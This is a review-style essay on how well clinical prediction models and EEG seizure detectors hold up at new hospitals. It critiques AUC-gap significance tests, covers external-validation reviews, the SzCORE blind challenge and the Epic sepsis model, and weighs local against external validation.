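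Chance plays a large part in a gap that small. The AUC varied between the five folds with a standard deviation of 0.041, about 14 times the gap. If about a fifth of the patients needed a tube, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, and the change in the true AUC could be anywhere from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.12. Holding out a different random fifth of the same patients could easily have given a gap of 0.05 in either direction without the model being any better or worse. The held-out AUC is more informative than the gap. Its 95% interval, by the same calculation, runs from about 0.75 to 0.96, which is good evidence that the model ranks patients well at that hospital.

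Ji and Zhao (2026), in *Comparison of multivariable logistic regression and machine learning models*, trained five kinds of model on 2,290 patients to predict who would leak saliva through the wound after surgery for throat cancer. They tested the models on 573 patients, of whom 52 had a leak. They compared the training and test AUCs with the DeLong test, a standard significance test for AUCs, "to check the generalization ability of each model".

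| Model | Training AUC | Held-out AUC | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.657 | 0.643 | 0.014 | 0.727 |
| Logistic regression | 0.787 | 0.753 | 0.034 | 0.367 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of small decision trees) | 0.870 | 0.759 | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Support vector machine | 0.818 | 0.658 | 0.160 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.884 | 0.716 | 0.168 | <0.001 |

Of the five models, the decision tree has the lowest AUC on held-out patients but passes this check, while XGBoost has the highest and fails. Ji and Zhao found that XGBoost's AUC was 0.116 higher than the decision tree's on the same held-out patients, a highly significant difference. A hospital that used the check to choose between them would pick the decision tree, which orders 36% of pairs wrongly, over XGBoost, which orders 24% wrongly.

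The test is misleading here because Ji and Zhao apparently did not cross-validate the training AUCs. This inflates the AUCs of flexible models such as random forests most, and has little effect on a decision tree that has learned little. The random forest that Zeng and colleagues built had an AUC of 1.000 on its training patients, so it would have failed Ji and Zhao's test with a gap of 0.147. It passed with a gap of 0.003 because Zeng and colleagues used the cross-validated AUC.

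Ji and Zhao's choice of logistic regression is defensible. The model's held-out AUC was practically the same as XGBoost's, its predicted risks were more accurate, and doctors can follow how it works. But passing the check for a small AUC difference between training and held-out patients adds little support for that choice. With a standard error of 0.038, the loss in AUC could be as large as 0.11, and the model's sensitivity fell from 74% in training to 60% in the held-out patients.

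A study may judge the AUC difference by a rule of thumb instead of a significance test. In *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for risk stratification*, Li, Qin and Xu (2026) estimated the probability of a blood clot in the lung in patients suspected of having one. The AUC of their chosen model was 0.843 in ten-fold cross-validation on 454 patients and 0.793 in 195 held-out patients. They hold that a model is not substantially overfitted if the two results differ by less than 10%, and conclude that theirs has "robust generalizability".

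This rule is better than a significance test in that it includes a margin, but Li and colleagues compare the margin with the observed difference and ignore the uncertainty in that difference. The standard error of the difference is about 0.037, so the true loss could be as large as 0.12, which is over the limit whether 10% means a tenth of 0.843 or 0.10 on the AUC scale. The margin is also generous, since an AUC of 0.76 would meet it, and at 0.76 the model would order 24% of pairs wrongly instead of 16%.

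The held-out AUC is probably a little too high as well. Li and colleagues trained eight kinds of model and selected the one with the highest AUC on the held-out patients, so those patients served as tuning data. If the eight models were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the selected model's measured AUC would be about 0.02 above its true AUC on average.

In the last example, the AUC was higher in the test patients than in the training patients. Li and Ren (2026), in *Development of a nomogram for predicting 2-year native liver survival*, predicted which infants with biliary atresia, a blockage of the bile ducts, would live for two years after surgery without a liver transplant. The AUC was 0.872 in 98 training patients and 0.971 in 36 test patients. They call the two results similar and infer "good external validity", although the difference is larger than the loss in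 the asthma study. A test based on the published confidence intervals would probably have found it significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. Li and Ren also report that they refitted the regression in the test patients. If the 0.971 comes from the refitted model, it shows how closely six predictors can fit 36 infants, and the original model remains untested.

### How much AUCs fall at other hospitals

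Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, traced 127 new models. Only 32 (25%) had any external validation, and entirely different researchers had validated only 22. The median change in AUC from the original development study to external validation was −0.05, and part of that drop may be ordinary optimism in the development AUC.

Deep learning models for radiology did no better. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* covers a 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng of 86 such algorithms. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data than on internal data, 42 had at least a modest drop and 21 had a substantial one. RSNA's *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, a summary card from the Radiological Society of North America, notes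 that the external data sets were typically smaller and that the studies varied too much to pool. Small test sets make individual results erratic, but chance alone would raise about as many results as it lowered, so it cannot explain 70 drops out of 86.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. It counted a validation as external only if the hospital was in a different place and had supplied no development data, so the split-sample tests in the five papers above would not have qualified. Of the 572 studies, 84 (15%) included such a validation or received one later, and 82 of these reported AUCs.

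On average, the AUC at the new hospital was 0.037 lower than in internal validation (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). This drop comes on top of any optimism that internal validation had already removed. The change in AUC varied between studies much more than chance would produce, from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in 18.

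Based on these figures, a hospital that knows only that an intensive care model did well in internal validation elsewhere should put the chance of losing more than 0.05 in AUC at about one in two. A small gap between cross-validation and a random held-out fifth hardly changes that estimate, because both numbers come from the original hospital. The hospital cannot tell from the review whether a particular model will lose that much. Knowing whether the model predicts death or another event hardly helps, since Rockenschaub and colleagues found practically the same loss in both groups. The difference was −0.003, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.019, which is narrow enough to exclude a difference of much more than 0.02.

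The review may underestimate how much performance detectors would lose at many hospitals. Two American databases, MIMIC and eICU, appear in 70 of the 84 validated studies, and 36 studies used no other data. In those 36, external validation only meant moving between two American sources, and a hospital in another country with different equipment and record-keeping could see a larger loss. Almost all the studies reported the AUC, but only 55 of the 84 reported sensitivity and 52 reported specificity, so the reviewers could measure the decline in how well detectors rank patients much better than the decline in performance at a threshold.

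In some fields, few models have been tested on external cohorts. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) covered 110 models, of which developers had tested 109 only on development or internal validation data. The other model had AUCs of 0.590 and 0.523 in two external cohorts, and the second figure is close to guessing. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* (2026) reviewed models that predict a drop in blood pressure after anaesthesia begins. The only externally validated model had an AUC of 0.654, while internal results ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. Another model had an AUC of exactly 1.000 on 318 later patients, which the reviewers attributed to overfitting, leaked data or chance. The two externally validated models performed poorly, but two are too few to show how often models fail on external data. The reviews found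 no other external results.

### Reviews that compare different models

Other recent reviews seem to contradict this, because their pooled AUCs are about as high in external validation as in internal validation. The table gives results from four of them: *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), on a facial pain disorder; *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (2025); *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025), on a bowel disease; and *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture* (2026), on broken bones that heal slowly or not at all.

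| Condition | Pooled AUC, internal validation | Pooled AUC, external validation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigeminal neuralgia | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.87) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86) |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.839 (0.787 to 0.890) | 0.830 (0.784 to 0.877) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.96) | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.95) |
| Fracture healing | 0.72 (0.41 to 0.90) | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.86) |

The two columns mostly describe different models. In the ulcerative colitis review, only 6 of 30 studies had both kinds of validation. Unlike Rockenschaub and colleagues, who compared each model with itself, these reviewers compared one group of models with another, and developers do not choose at random which models to test elsewhere.

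Suppose there are ten models, five with an internal AUC of 0.90 and five with 0.70. Developers test only the five better models at other hospitals, where each drops to 0.82. The pooled internal AUC of all ten models is 0.80 and the pooled external AUC of the five is 0.82, so the models seem to improve slightly at new hospitals, although every model tested there lost 0.08.

The trigeminal neuralgia reviewers also infer similar performance from a non-significant difference. They compared the pooled internal AUC, from five studies, with the pooled external AUC, from two, and found a p-value of 0.492. They write that the limited evidence "suggests consistent performance", but add that external validation is scarce and restricted to a few places.

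The diabetic kidney disease reviewers calculated prediction intervals, which show where the AUC of a further study would probably fall. The interval was 0.64 to 0.97 for external validation and 0.56 to 1.00 for internal validation. They interpreted the narrower external interval as a sign of better generalisability. But that interval still includes both poor and nearly perfect models, so a hospital can learn very little from the pooled AUC of 0.830 about the model it is thinking of buying.

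### Which way publication bias pushes

Publication bias can distort these comparisons. Developers who test their detector at another hospital and see it fail may not publish the result, or may rebuild the detector and publish only the second attempt. Reviewers would then see too few large losses and underestimate the average loss. Siontis and colleagues found no external validation for 75% of the models they traced, and these models could also be worse than the rest, since developers have more reason to test a promising model.

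Selection on the internal result has the opposite effect. Developers try several algorithms and report the best, and journals favour high AUCs, so published internal AUCs tend to be too high by chance. Part of that excess disappears on any new data, even data from the same hospital. When a study had several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation, so part of their average loss of 0.037 probably has this cause. Independent researchers may also be more inclined to publish a failure than a confirmation.

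Statistical checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Rockenschaub and colleagues report no obvious sign of it. The ulcerative colitis reviewers found signs of it in the internal results. When they removed one small study that they thought was overfitted, the pooled internal AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.78. In the fracture review, one common test indicated bias in both internal and external results, but another did not. These checks test for small studies with unusually good results, so they can miss external tests that developers ran but never reported.

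For a hospital, failures missing from the reviews matter more than inflated internal AUCs. The hospital starts from the published AUC, so it will see the full loss from that figure, whatever the cause. Missing failures make its estimate of that loss too optimistic, so the averages in these reviews are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the loss for a model that nobody has yet tested elsewhere.

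### What the guidelines ask for

Under the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI, researchers who evaluate a model should justify their sample size, give performance estimates with confidence intervals, and describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. Reviewers use a companion tool, PROBAST+AI (2025), to judge the risk of bias in prediction studies. Its questions about evaluation cover, among other things, the source of the patients, the sample size and the choice of performance measures. Neither has an item on concluding from "no significant difference" that a model generalises.

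Following the guideline does not prevent the mistake. Liu and colleagues state that they adhered strictly to TRIPOD-AI, and Ji and Zhao state that they followed TRIPOD+AI. The guideline did help indirectly, because Liu and colleagues published an interval for each AUC, from which a reader can work out that the loss in AUC might be as large as 0.22. QUADAS-C, which reviewers use to assess the quality of studies comparing diagnostic tests, also has no questions about bias from statistical choices. Chen and colleagues reviewed 200 studies partly to draft such questions.

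Many researchers omit items that have been in TRIPOD since 2015. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of External Validation Studies Needs Improvement*, examined 287 cancer prediction studies published in June and July 2023. Of these, 89 included external validation, counting splits by date or place as external. Researchers gave confidence intervals for performance in 52 of the 89 and assessed calibration in 57. Only one study reported a sample size calculation. In 31 of the validations the data were clustered, for example by hospital, and none of those research teams examined whether the model's performance varied between clusters.

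## Independent tests and experience in clinical use

Developers who test their own detector choose the patients, the scoring rules and whether to publish. An independent test takes most of those choices away from them. Few detectors have gone through one, and researchers have studied even fewer in hospital use.

### A blind challenge for 28 seizure detectors

*Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) reports the SzCORE challenge, the largest independent test of seizure detectors so far. Nineteen teams submitted 30 finished programs that mark epileptic seizures in EEG, of which 28 could be run. The developers could train on any data but never had access to the test recordings, which came from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy hospital and contained 398 seizures in 4,360 hours. Three specialists marked the seizures independently and settled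 disagreements by discussion.

The organisers ran every program themselves and scored it by event. A mark counted as correct if it overlapped a real seizure at all, with a tolerance of 30 seconds before the seizure and 60 seconds after it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of marks that were correct), so it is low if either one is low. The organisers calculated the scores for each patient and then averaged them, so a patient with many seizures counted no more than one with few. The table gives eight of the 28 results.

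| Detector | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| S4Seizure, version 2 | 27% | 30% | 25% | 2 |
| S4Seizure, version 1 | 27% | 49% | 19% | 7 |
| HySEIZa, version 1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| S4Seizure, version 3 | 22% | 56% | 14% | 13 |
| Random Forest | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1 |
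| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

The average patient had six seizures in 67 hours of recording. At the winner's rates, a detector would mark about two of them and raise about four false alarms. More than half of the 28 detectors had an F1 score of 6% or lower. STORM found almost every seizure but raised a false alarm every five minutes.

The three versions of S4Seizure differ in their operating threshold. If that is the only difference, they all have the same AUC, yet one detects 30% of seizures with two false alarms a day and another detects 56% with 13 a day.

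A preprint of May 2025 gave the winner's F1 score as 43%. The score probably changed because of how patients in whom a detector marks nothing are counted. Precision is undefined for these patients, because there are no marks to check, and the 2026 paper counts it as zero. Suppose a detector marks something in six patients out of ten, and half of its marks are correct in each of those six. Its average precision is 50% if the other four patients are left out and 30% if they count as zero. The stricter rule makes sense here, because every patient in the test had at least one seizure, so a detector that marked nothing had missed every seizure in that patient.

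### Why the scores fell

Nearly all the developers had reported higher F1 scores, often much higher, on data they had chosen themselves. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in data sets and evaluation methods. The Danish recordings included children and patients who could walk around with portable equipment, so they probably contained more disturbances than many public data sets.

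But a detector's F1 score can also drop without any change in the detector, because the score depends on how often seizures occur. Take a detector that finds half of all seizures and raises five false alarms a day. In patients with ten seizures a day, it finds five, so its precision and F1 score are both 50%. In patients with two seizures a day, it finds one, so its precision is 17% and its F1 score 25%. The Danish patients averaged about two a day. In *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE*, researchers rebuilt three published detectors and rescored them under the same rules. They also link differences between data sets to seizure frequency. The detectors' sensitivity was above 90%, but their precision was only 10–40%.

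The challenge therefore gives strong evidence that self-reported scores predicted performance on these patients poorly, and weaker evidence about how much the detectors' ability to rank seizure above non-seizure had fallen. The organisers published no AUCs. They also did not ask developers for the gap between their cross-validated and held-out AUCs, so nobody can check whether the detectors with the smallest gaps lost the least performance.

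### Good averages and failed patients

Dan and colleagues ranked all 28 detectors on each patient separately. HySEIZa version 1 was the most consistent, with the best average rank, although its F1 score was only the sixth highest. Some detectors mark few events, so they do very well on the patients whose seizures they find and score zero on the rest.

In 15 of the 65 patients (23%), all of the top five detectors had an F1 score of zero. Since these detectors work in different ways, Dan and colleagues suspect that the patients' seizures had patterns that no submission had learned. A pooled figure would not show these failures, and a test on 20 or 30 patients might have included only a handful of these patients. Short seizures were also harder to detect. Seizures found by fewer than a quarter of the detectors had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for seizures found by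 more than three quarters.

For 91% of false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors made the same mistake. A hospital that required several detectors to agree might therefore avoid many false alarms but miss more seizures.

The ranking at the top is uncertain. Seven detectors were statistically indistinguishable from the one with the best average rank, though that alone may just mean that 65 patients were too few to separate them. The evidence of similarity is stronger for HySEIZa and the top-ranked detector. The effect size between them was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of superiority of 0.505, where 0.5 means neither is favoured.

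The blind test covered only one cohort, recorded at one hospital with one make of amplifier, and most of the patients were adults. Dan and colleagues call for future challenges to include several centres. They also compare the winner with commercial software, which reached an F1 score of up to 44% in an earlier study. That study used different patients and slightly more lenient scoring, so the two scores can't be used to tell which is better.

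### The Helsinki detector's relatives in other hospitals

Tapani and colleagues tested their detector on newborns at their own hospital. Other groups have since tested related detectors elsewhere, and the results vary with who ran the test and how they ran it.

Daly, Lightbody and Temko (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of deep learning know-how and data*, ran the public version of the Helsinki detector on 410 hours of EEG from five newborns in Cork. They used only five babies because the program takes almost two hours to process each hour of recording. The detector's AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.955 in cross-validation at Helsinki. O'Shea and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.894 in another 18 babies from Cork. Five babies are too few to be convincing on their own, but the agreement between the two tests suggests that a loss of about 0.06 is real at that hospital. Both tests were run by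 researchers in Cork who were developing a competing detector.

Daly and colleagues then trained their own neural network on the same 79 Helsinki newborns. Its AUC on the five Cork babies was 0.977, higher than the older method's, so the Helsinki recordings contained enough information to train a better detector for those babies. They also trained the network on 72 Cork newborns and tested both versions on 78 others from Cork.

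| Training data | AUC | AUC where specificity exceeds 90% | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 newborns, Helsinki | 0.963 | 0.723 | 0.304 |
| 72 newborns, Cork | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.614 |

The two AUCs differ by only 0.020. The second column covers only the thresholds with few false alarms, the ones a hospital would use, and the gap there is seven times as large. The last column, which measures the trade-off between precision and sensitivity, doubles because seizures took up only 1.3% of the recordings, so even a small false-alarm rate swamps the true detections. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hospital, since the Cork training set was also eight times larger.

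Daly and colleagues report that all their AUC differences are statistically significant, but their test treats more than 16 million data points as independent. The significance is therefore little evidence that the differences would hold in other babies.

They also found a simple way to adapt a detector to a new hospital. They ran the Helsinki-trained network on 169 hours of unlabelled EEG from 53 Cork newborns, discarded the 1.5% for which its output was least certain, labelled the rest "no seizure", and trained the network again with these recordings added. The AUC rose only from 0.963 to 0.968, but the AUC at high specificity rose from 0.723 to 0.783.

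Another independent group, at TU Ilmenau, tested the method on 23 newborns. The results support the view that it still works with nine electrodes instead of 19, but there is no figure for any loss in performance.

### Three detectors on the same American newborns

Keene, Abend and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, compared three detectors on 3,402 hours of EEG from 34 newborns with brain injury or dysfunction. They tested Persyst 15, a commercial product, and two detectors that they refer to by number. Stevenson and Vanhatalo, two of the Helsinki developers, took part in the study, so it was not fully independent of people who develop these detectors.

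| Detector | Median share of seizures found | Median false detections per day |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 69% | 87 |
| Persyst 15 | 59% | 2.5 |
| Detector 2 | 33% | 5.2 |

Each detector identified at least 90% of the babies who had seizures, a good result for a screening tool, but also marked at least one false seizure in every baby who had none. There were only four such babies, and the same thing happened with the four in the Helsinki held-out cohort. Eight babies is a small sample, but the results suggest that at least one detection in a long recording is poor evidence that a baby has seizures.

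The study also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Detector 1 found the most seizures but raised a false alarm every 17 minutes, while Persyst 15 found somewhat fewer and raised one about every ten hours. Staff would probably prefer Persyst 15, unless someone could reset detector 1's threshold to reduce its false alarms. The abstract gives no curve to show whether this is possible.

### A larger network with near-perfect AUCs

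Hogan and colleagues trained the network described in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG* on 202 newborns in Cork. They then tested the finished network themselves on 51 other newborns from the same hospital and on the 79 from Helsinki.

| | Cork, 51 newborns | Helsinki, 79 newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUC | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 73% |
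| Specificity | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 62% | 85% |
| False detections per hour | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The AUC fell by only 0.014 in the other country and remained excellent, and no earlier detector that Hogan and colleagues list had a higher pooled AUC on the Helsinki data. But sensitivity fell by 16 points. Precision rose because seizures take up much more of the short Helsinki recordings. These figures probably overstate the detector's performance in both countries. Hogan and colleagues scored it against the unanimous opinion of three experts, and according to Kljajic and colleagues, unanimous scoring discards the stretches on which experts disagree. Those stretches are likely to be the hardest to classify.

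Hogan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the AUC. Their smallest network had a pooled AUC of 0.980 on the Helsinki babies, compared with 0.982 for the largest, but made about ten times as many false detections per hour. These two networks could have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 on the AUC.

They are less careful with their headline claim of expert-level performance. They replaced one expert at a time with the network and measured how much the agreement between raters (kappa) dropped. The drop was 0.094 in Cork (95% interval −0.005 to 0.189) and 0.082 in Helsinki (−0.002 to 0.156). They conclude that the network performs at expert level because both intervals just include zero, the same rule that Tapani and colleagues used for their retrained detector, but both intervals also include a drop of 0.15.

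Hogan and O'Toole, who built this network, also co-wrote the guidance by Kljajic and colleagues. It now recommends testing on held-out babies and reporting sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values, how well the detector tracks the minutes of seizure per hour, and at least one measure that accounts for how rare seizures are. It still includes a test of equivalence with experts.

### A detector that had to meet a stated limit

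Ceribell, an American company, sells a detector called Clarity for newborns and infants. It also paid for the prizes in the SzCORE challenge but had no control over the challenge. *Validation of a New AI Seizure Detection Algorithm*, a 2025 preprint, covers 756 recordings from three US hospitals, 75 of which contained seizures. The AUC was 0.96, and the preprint reports equivalent performance across preterm babies, term babies and infants, and across the hospitals.

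Anand, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a New Algorithm for Automated Seizure Detection*, report on 539 recordings that appear to be part of the same collection. Ceribell funded the work and employs five of the twelve authors. The AUC was 0.96 in term babies and infants but 0.91 in preterm babies, so the detector wrongly ordered more than twice the share of seizure and non-seizure pairs in the preterm group. The larger data set may have narrowed this gap, but neither abstract states a margin, so a reader can't tell how large a difference "equivalent" allows.

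The detector was right about 99% of the recordings it cleared. This is the most reassuring figure, but it partly reflects how rare seizures were. Only 74 of the 539 recordings contained any, so a program that cleared every recording would have been right 86% of the time. Going by the published sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 84%, at least half of the recordings flagged at the lower alert level were false alarms.

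The company took a better approach in its submission to the FDA. According to the clearance documents published by Innolitics, it tested the detector on 713 patients under one year old, none of whom had contributed training data. The test required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 70%, and the upper end for false alarms to be no more than 0.446 per hour. For the mildest category of seizure activity, sensitivity was 91% (86% to 95%) and false alarms were 0.20 per hour (0.18 to 0.23). The detector also met both limits for the two more severe categories.

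These limits serve as a margin, because a small or noisy study would not have met them. They are absolute, so the detector's performance in training doesn't affect whether it passes. They are also generous, since a detector that missed a quarter of the episodes could pass in a large enough study, and so could one that raised ten false alarms a day.

### Tests in which performance held

Some tools keep their performance in a new setting. In *Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis*, Hermans, Dereymaeker and colleagues (2026) describe a program they developed in Leuven, Belgium, to estimate a newborn's brain age from the EEG and detect quiet sleep. They tested it on 17 other babies there and on 24 in Oxford, where staff used different amplifiers and electrode positions.

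| | Leuven | Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in brain age | 0.50 weeks | 0.55 weeks |
| Agreement with an expert on quiet sleep (kappa) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Several design choices probably helped. The program uses only electrode pairs that both hospitals recorded. It also excludes from the age estimate any 30-second segment with disturbances, signals unlike its training data or low confidence. In a typical recording, it dropped 22% of segments in Leuven and 16% in Oxford.

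The test was also easier than a seizure study. None of the babies had neurological abnormalities, and an expert from Leuven labelled the sleep stages in the Oxford recordings, so differences in labelling between the hospitals could not lower the score. With so few babies, the true loss might be larger than the loss in the table.

*Detection of epileptic spasms using foundational AI and smartphone videos* also found similar performance in new patients. The researchers fixed the model and its threshold, then tested them on smartphone videos of 26 other infants with spasms, a type of seizure. The AUC was 0.98 (0.94 to 1.0), about as high as in the original data, and sensitivity was 89%.

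Specificity was 100%, with a published confidence interval of 100% to 100%. That interval can't be right for a sample of only 31 normal video clips, each five seconds long. Even if every clip came from a different child, an exact calculation gives a lower limit of about 89%. An hour of video contains 720 such clips, so a specificity of 99% would mean about seven false alarms an hour. The researchers used further data sets to measure the false-alarm rate, which the clips alone could not establish.

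*Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a prospective multicentre study, reports that a detector based on heart rhythm found 90.5% of 42 seizures, with a median of 1.1 false alarms a day. The researchers fixed the algorithm beforehand, but used it only in the 47% of patients whose heart rhythm changed during their first recorded seizure. They also set each patient's threshold from that patient's first 24 hours. Four patients accounted for 65 of the 90 false alarms. The study shows that the detector works for patients whom doctors can identify in advance, which is a narrower but more useful finding than a general claim that it generalises.

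### Models that worked in one trial only

The starkest failure was in psychiatry. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) used five trials of antipsychotic drugs with 1,511 patients in total. Its models used 125 measurements, such as symptom scores and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's symptoms would fall by at least 25% within four weeks. All five trials had collected the same measurements, so the failure could not be due to differences in which variables were recorded.

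Chekroud, Hawrelak and colleagues published the full analysis in 2024 as *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. The models predicted outcomes well within the trial they were built on, but no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials and predicting the one left out did not help either. Cross-validation within a trial gave a fair estimate only of how the model would do on more patients from that trial.

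*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* had more success with fewer predictors. Models that used 33 informative predictors generalised after training on 384 patients, but models with many uninformative predictors did not, even after training on 1,414. Overfitting to uninformative predictors may partly explain why models with 125 predictors failed, though the two studies predicted different outcomes.

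Calibration can also fail in new patients even when the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) stays the same. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of non-remission in psychosis that researchers transferred between patients with established schizophrenia and patients in a first episode. The model built on first-episode patients had a calibration error of 0.18 in both groups, but it overestimated risk in first-episode patients and underestimated it in those with established schizophrenia. A doctor who had learned to adjust its predictions downward for first-episode patients would have made them less accurate for the other group.

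### Detectors in hospital use

Developers usually test detectors on selected recordings rather than the full range that hospitals record. *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software* tested Persyst's commercial software on routine EEGs at a specialist centre. The software detects spikes, brief abnormal waves that occur between seizures and help diagnose epilepsy. Sensitivity was 81%, compared with 95–100% in earlier comparable studies, and specificity was 60%.

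Only about one in five positive results was correct. These figures imply that about 11% of the recordings contained spikes, so most positives would be false even with a much better specificity. The researchers suggest that the false positives could explain why clinicians have little trust in the software. They can't say why it did worse than in earlier studies, because those used other versions, patients and reference standards. The software was right in 96% of the recordings it cleared, so it can still help to rule out spikes.

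A detector that performs well also needs to change what staff do. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a review, reports only one randomised trial of an automated seizure detector, ANSeR (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020). Staff who had the detector did not identify more of the babies with seizures than staff with ordinary EEG monitoring, but they recognised a larger share of the hours in which seizures occurred (66% against 45%). Comparing AUCs could not have predicted either result, because both depend on how staff respond to the detector.

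The best-known case in general medicine is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built it into its electronic health records software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

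Lyons and colleagues (2023) then tested the same model at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, although the hospitals shared an owner and a records system. A developer who had validated the model at only one of them could have found it nearly useless or moderately good, and either result would have been accurate for that hospital.

### One validation or many

Results like these have led some researchers to reject the idea that a study can settle whether a model generalises. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) call broad generalisability a myth and argue that researchers should instead work out where, when and why a model is useful. A model that works at only one hospital can still benefit that hospital's patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", because patients and measurements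 differ between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) want to replace external validation with local validation, done by each hospital before it uses a model and regularly afterwards.

The sepsis model is good evidence for this view, since results differed even among nine neighbouring hospitals. Software updates are another reason to repeat tests. According to documents published by Innolitics, the FDA's clearance of Clarity includes a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new submission. The version a hospital runs in two years may therefore differ from the one in the validation study.

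However, "replace" goes too far, because external validation is an efficient way to reject weak detectors. One blind test in Denmark showed that more than half of the SzCORE submissions were far from ready for clinical use, so other hospitals don't need to test those detectors again. A detector that passes may still fail elsewhere, but one that does badly on 65 varied patients should not be tried on others without a good reason.

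Many hospitals also can't run a useful test of their own. They need specialists to label the recordings, and they buy the detector because they are short of specialists. Small hospitals have too few cases as well. If a unit sees ten babies with seizures in a year and the detector identifies nine of them, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 55% to nearly 100%. If the unit repeated the test every year, changes in the result would mostly reflect chance, and treating "no significant change since last year" as proof of stability would repeat the developers' mistake.

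Shared testing can reduce the work for each hospital. Dan and colleagues have kept their platform open, so hospitals can run detectors on their own EEG under the same scoring rules, though they still need someone to label the recordings. Several small units could each label a few recordings and pool the results, as long as they also report each hospital's results separately. A large hospital can go further and run a detector silently for some months, comparing its alarms with the staff's findings before anyone acts on the alarms.
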